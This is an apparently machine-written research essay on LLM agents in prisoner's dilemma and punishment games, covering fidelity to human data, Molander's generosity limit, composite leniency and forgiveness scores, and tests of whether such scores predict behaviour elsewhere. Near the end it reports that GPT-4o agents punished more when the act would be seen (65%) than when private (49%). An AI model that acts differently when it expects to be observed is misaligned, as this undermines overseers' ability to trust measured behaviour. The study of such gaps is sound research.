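A group of agents can also produce a total similar to a human group's when its members follow different rules from people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in one of two networks. One was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the grid and chose a version of Llama 4, whose cooperation came closest to the human figures.

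Groups of Llama agents reproduced the early fall in human cooperation and its later levelling off, but the match was loose. Their average cooperation was 29% on the grid, compared with 37% for people, and 31% on the other network, compared with 41%. Llama was also chosen as the best of nine models, which guarantees some resemblance.

The models' individual decision rules matched people's much less well. The researchers calculated how likely a player was to cooperate given the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. On the grid, after a player's own cooperation, the models' probabilities differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. After a player's own defection, the models' probability of cooperating changed with the share of cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from people's. The models also varied less from one another than people did. On the grid, the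 standard deviation in individual cooperation rates was 7 percentage points for the models and 17 for people. On the other network, hypothetical players who ignored their neighbours and cooperated at random, at the average human rate, would have matched the spread of human cooperation rates better than the models did.

Replacing 20% of the models with random players reduced the 39-point error to 25 points. It did not repair the response after defection.

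### Deterrence or generosity

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should retaliate promptly. Some argue that an agent that lets attacks pass will invite more of them, others that prompt retaliation turns accidents into feuds.

The payoffs set a limit on how generous an agent can safely be. Suppose it always cooperates after its partner cooperates and lets a fraction $q$ of defections pass. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects once gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round the partner cooperates again and gets 3 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, for an average loss of $3(1-q)$. The defection pays if

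$$2 > 3(1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \tfrac13 .$$

When $q$ is above one third, a partner can profit by defecting every other round. A partner that always defects earns $5q + (1-q)$ a round, which exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation only when $q$ is above one half. At $q = 0.4$, the partner would earn 2.6 points a round by always defecting, but 3.1 by defecting every other round, which would leave the generous agent with 2.1. An experimenter who tested the agent only against a script that always defects would miss this weakness.

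Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit the general limit to Per Molander:

$$q_{\max} = \min\left\{\frac{2R-S-T}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}$$

The limit varies from game to game. If cooperating costs 2 points and gives the partner 3, the limit is 1/3, but if it gives the partner 8, the limit is 3/4. These figures assume the game never ends. With the usual payoffs and a probability $\delta$ of another round, the partner risks less by defecting, and the limit falls to $1 - 2/(3\delta)$, which is 0.26 when $\delta$ is 0.9 and 0.11 when it is 0.75. The limit reaches zero when $\delta$ is 2/3, which is also Axelrod's threshold for tit-for-tat.

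Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even very rare errors sharply worsen tit-for-tat's results, and that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without inviting exploitation. When two copies of an agent play each other, the formula for $c$ simplifies to $q/(q+1-p)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.01$, which is tit-for-tat with a 1% error rate, cooperation is 50% and each agent averages 2.25 points a round. A more generous agent, with $q$ raised to 1/3, cooperates 97% of the time and averages 2.97 points.

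A simulation that Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe supports both arguments. It began with equal numbers of agents playing each of 100 rules, and rules that earned more became more common. At first, a rule close to constant defection spread. A near copy of tit-for-tat then replaced it. Much later, a generous rule, the one closest to forgiving a third of defections, replaced the near copy and won. Strict retaliation had allowed the generous rule to spread by removing the exploiters.

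Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied simple strategies in a game where players take turns and make errors. One of the equilibria they found is a cooperative mixture of strategies, the most common of which they call Forgiver.

When agents punish directly, deterrence depends on how punishers react to counter-punishment. Wolff (2009), in *Counterpunishment revisited*, modelled a population of free riders, contributors who never punish, and contributors who punish free riders. Some members of each type hit back when punished. People in the model tend to switch to types that earn more, but they also copy common types. Cooperation is easier to sustain with more rounds of retaliation, as long as the punishers do not hit back. If they do, cooperation is harder to sustain than in a game without retaliation.

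This is weaker support for deterrence than it seems. The model divides differences in earnings by the largest difference possible in the game. Longer feuds increase that maximum, so earnings have less influence on people's choices and copying has more. Punishers survive partly because copying protects a type that is already common.

The model is also very sensitive to small changes. In one example, 67.5% of the population start as punishers and 37% of each type hit back. Cooperation survives with zero or four rounds of retaliation, but collapses with one. If 36% hit back instead, cooperation also survives with one round.

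Wolff uses this sensitivity to explain why experiments disagree. In some, counter-punishment removed the benefit of punishment, while in others contributions stayed as high as they were without counter-punishment. Wolff acknowledges that those experiments also differed in the effect of a punishment point and in the rule for ending a round. In the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, cooperation rose despite frequent feuds.

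A good level of leniency is therefore high enough to tolerate the errors that occur in a particular game but low enough that partners can't exploit it.

### One number or several

Someone choosing one of ten models needs a ranking, and a published index at least makes its weights visible. Without an index, readers will probably combine the scores themselves, with weights that nobody can check. But the weights can decide the ranking, as the severity weights did in the wargame of Rivera and colleagues.

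Suppose one agent lets 90% of first harmful acts pass but, once it has retaliated, takes only 20% of its chances to return to cooperation. Another agent lets 30% of first harmful acts pass and takes 70% of its chances to return to cooperation after retaliating.

| | Patient agent | Quick-tempered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Forgiveness | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 |
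| Index with forgiveness counted double | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The patient agent comes first whenever leniency gets more than 45% of the weight. Nothing in the two scores shows whether it should.

Averaging also lets one strength make up for a dangerous weakness. With equal weights, an agent that scores 1 on leniency and 0 on forgiveness would get 0.5, although its first feud would never end. A simple average also always rewards extra leniency, even above the level at which partners begin to exploit it. Retaliation ratios have no upper limit, so they have to be rescaled before averaging. If the analyst rescales them by the spread among the tested models, adding a new model changes every model's score.

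An alternative is to calculate a result that matters, such as the expected number of retaliations. Once an agent with forgiveness $f$ starts retaliating, it does so $1/f$ times on average. After a single provocation, the patient agent retaliates 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 times on average, and the quick-tempered agent 0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1 time. If retaliation has already started, the averages are 5 and 1.43 and the order reverses, so the ranking still depends on the situation, although the units now have a clear meaning.

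Huynh and colleagues plot each model on several axes rather than giving a single ranking. The axes include how much the model's behaviour varies, how closely it follows an assigned personality and how much it changes between languages. For agents that may feud, it makes sense to publish the separate scores and add a combined index only for a specified game, set of partners and rate of provocation.

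### Predicting behaviour outside the game

A researcher could test whether a score predicts behaviour elsewhere by measuring many agents in a game, recording a prediction for each, and then observing them in a different task in which someone provokes them. For language models, the second task might be a negotiation with an abusive customer or a software project in which another agent keeps deleting their work. The score should be better than the cooperation rate at predicting which agents retaliate and which make peace.

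Such a test needs many agents. With 25 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and with ten models it has to exceed 0.63. Related models behave alike, so the real thresholds are higher. Both tasks also have to use the same model versions, since scores shift so much between generations.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tested a narrower generalization, from one game to another. GPT-4o agents watched a player keep $10 instead of sharing it and could pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. They then received money from a new player and decided how much to return. Agents that had punished returned 55% on average, and the others returned 45%. In the original human experiment, the figures were 45% and 37%.

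The gap was about one standard deviation for the agents but only a third of one for people, so punishment predicted later behaviour better for the agents than for people. The design may have produced some of this consistency. The differences between agents came from personas, and without personas every agent punished. Before each decision, the program also prompted the agent to describe its approach to fairness, given its background and past actions. Since the agents were punishing on someone else's behalf, the result doesn't show that a measure of retaliation would predict later behaviour in the same way.

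Agents were also more likely to punish when the next player would learn of the decision (65% did) than when it stayed private (49%). A score from a public game could therefore poorly predict what an agent does when it expects nobody to find out.

*Dating Aggression and Observed Behaviors in a Nonconflictual Situation* observed dating couples in the laboratory, in a situation without conflict. People's negative behaviour was linked to their partner's physical aggression in the relationship, while their positive behaviour was linked only to their own aggression. These correlations don't validate a score from a game, because the couples weren't playing one. But they suggest that a test of whether a score predicts behaviour should measure both partners, because one person's history may help to predict the other's behaviour.
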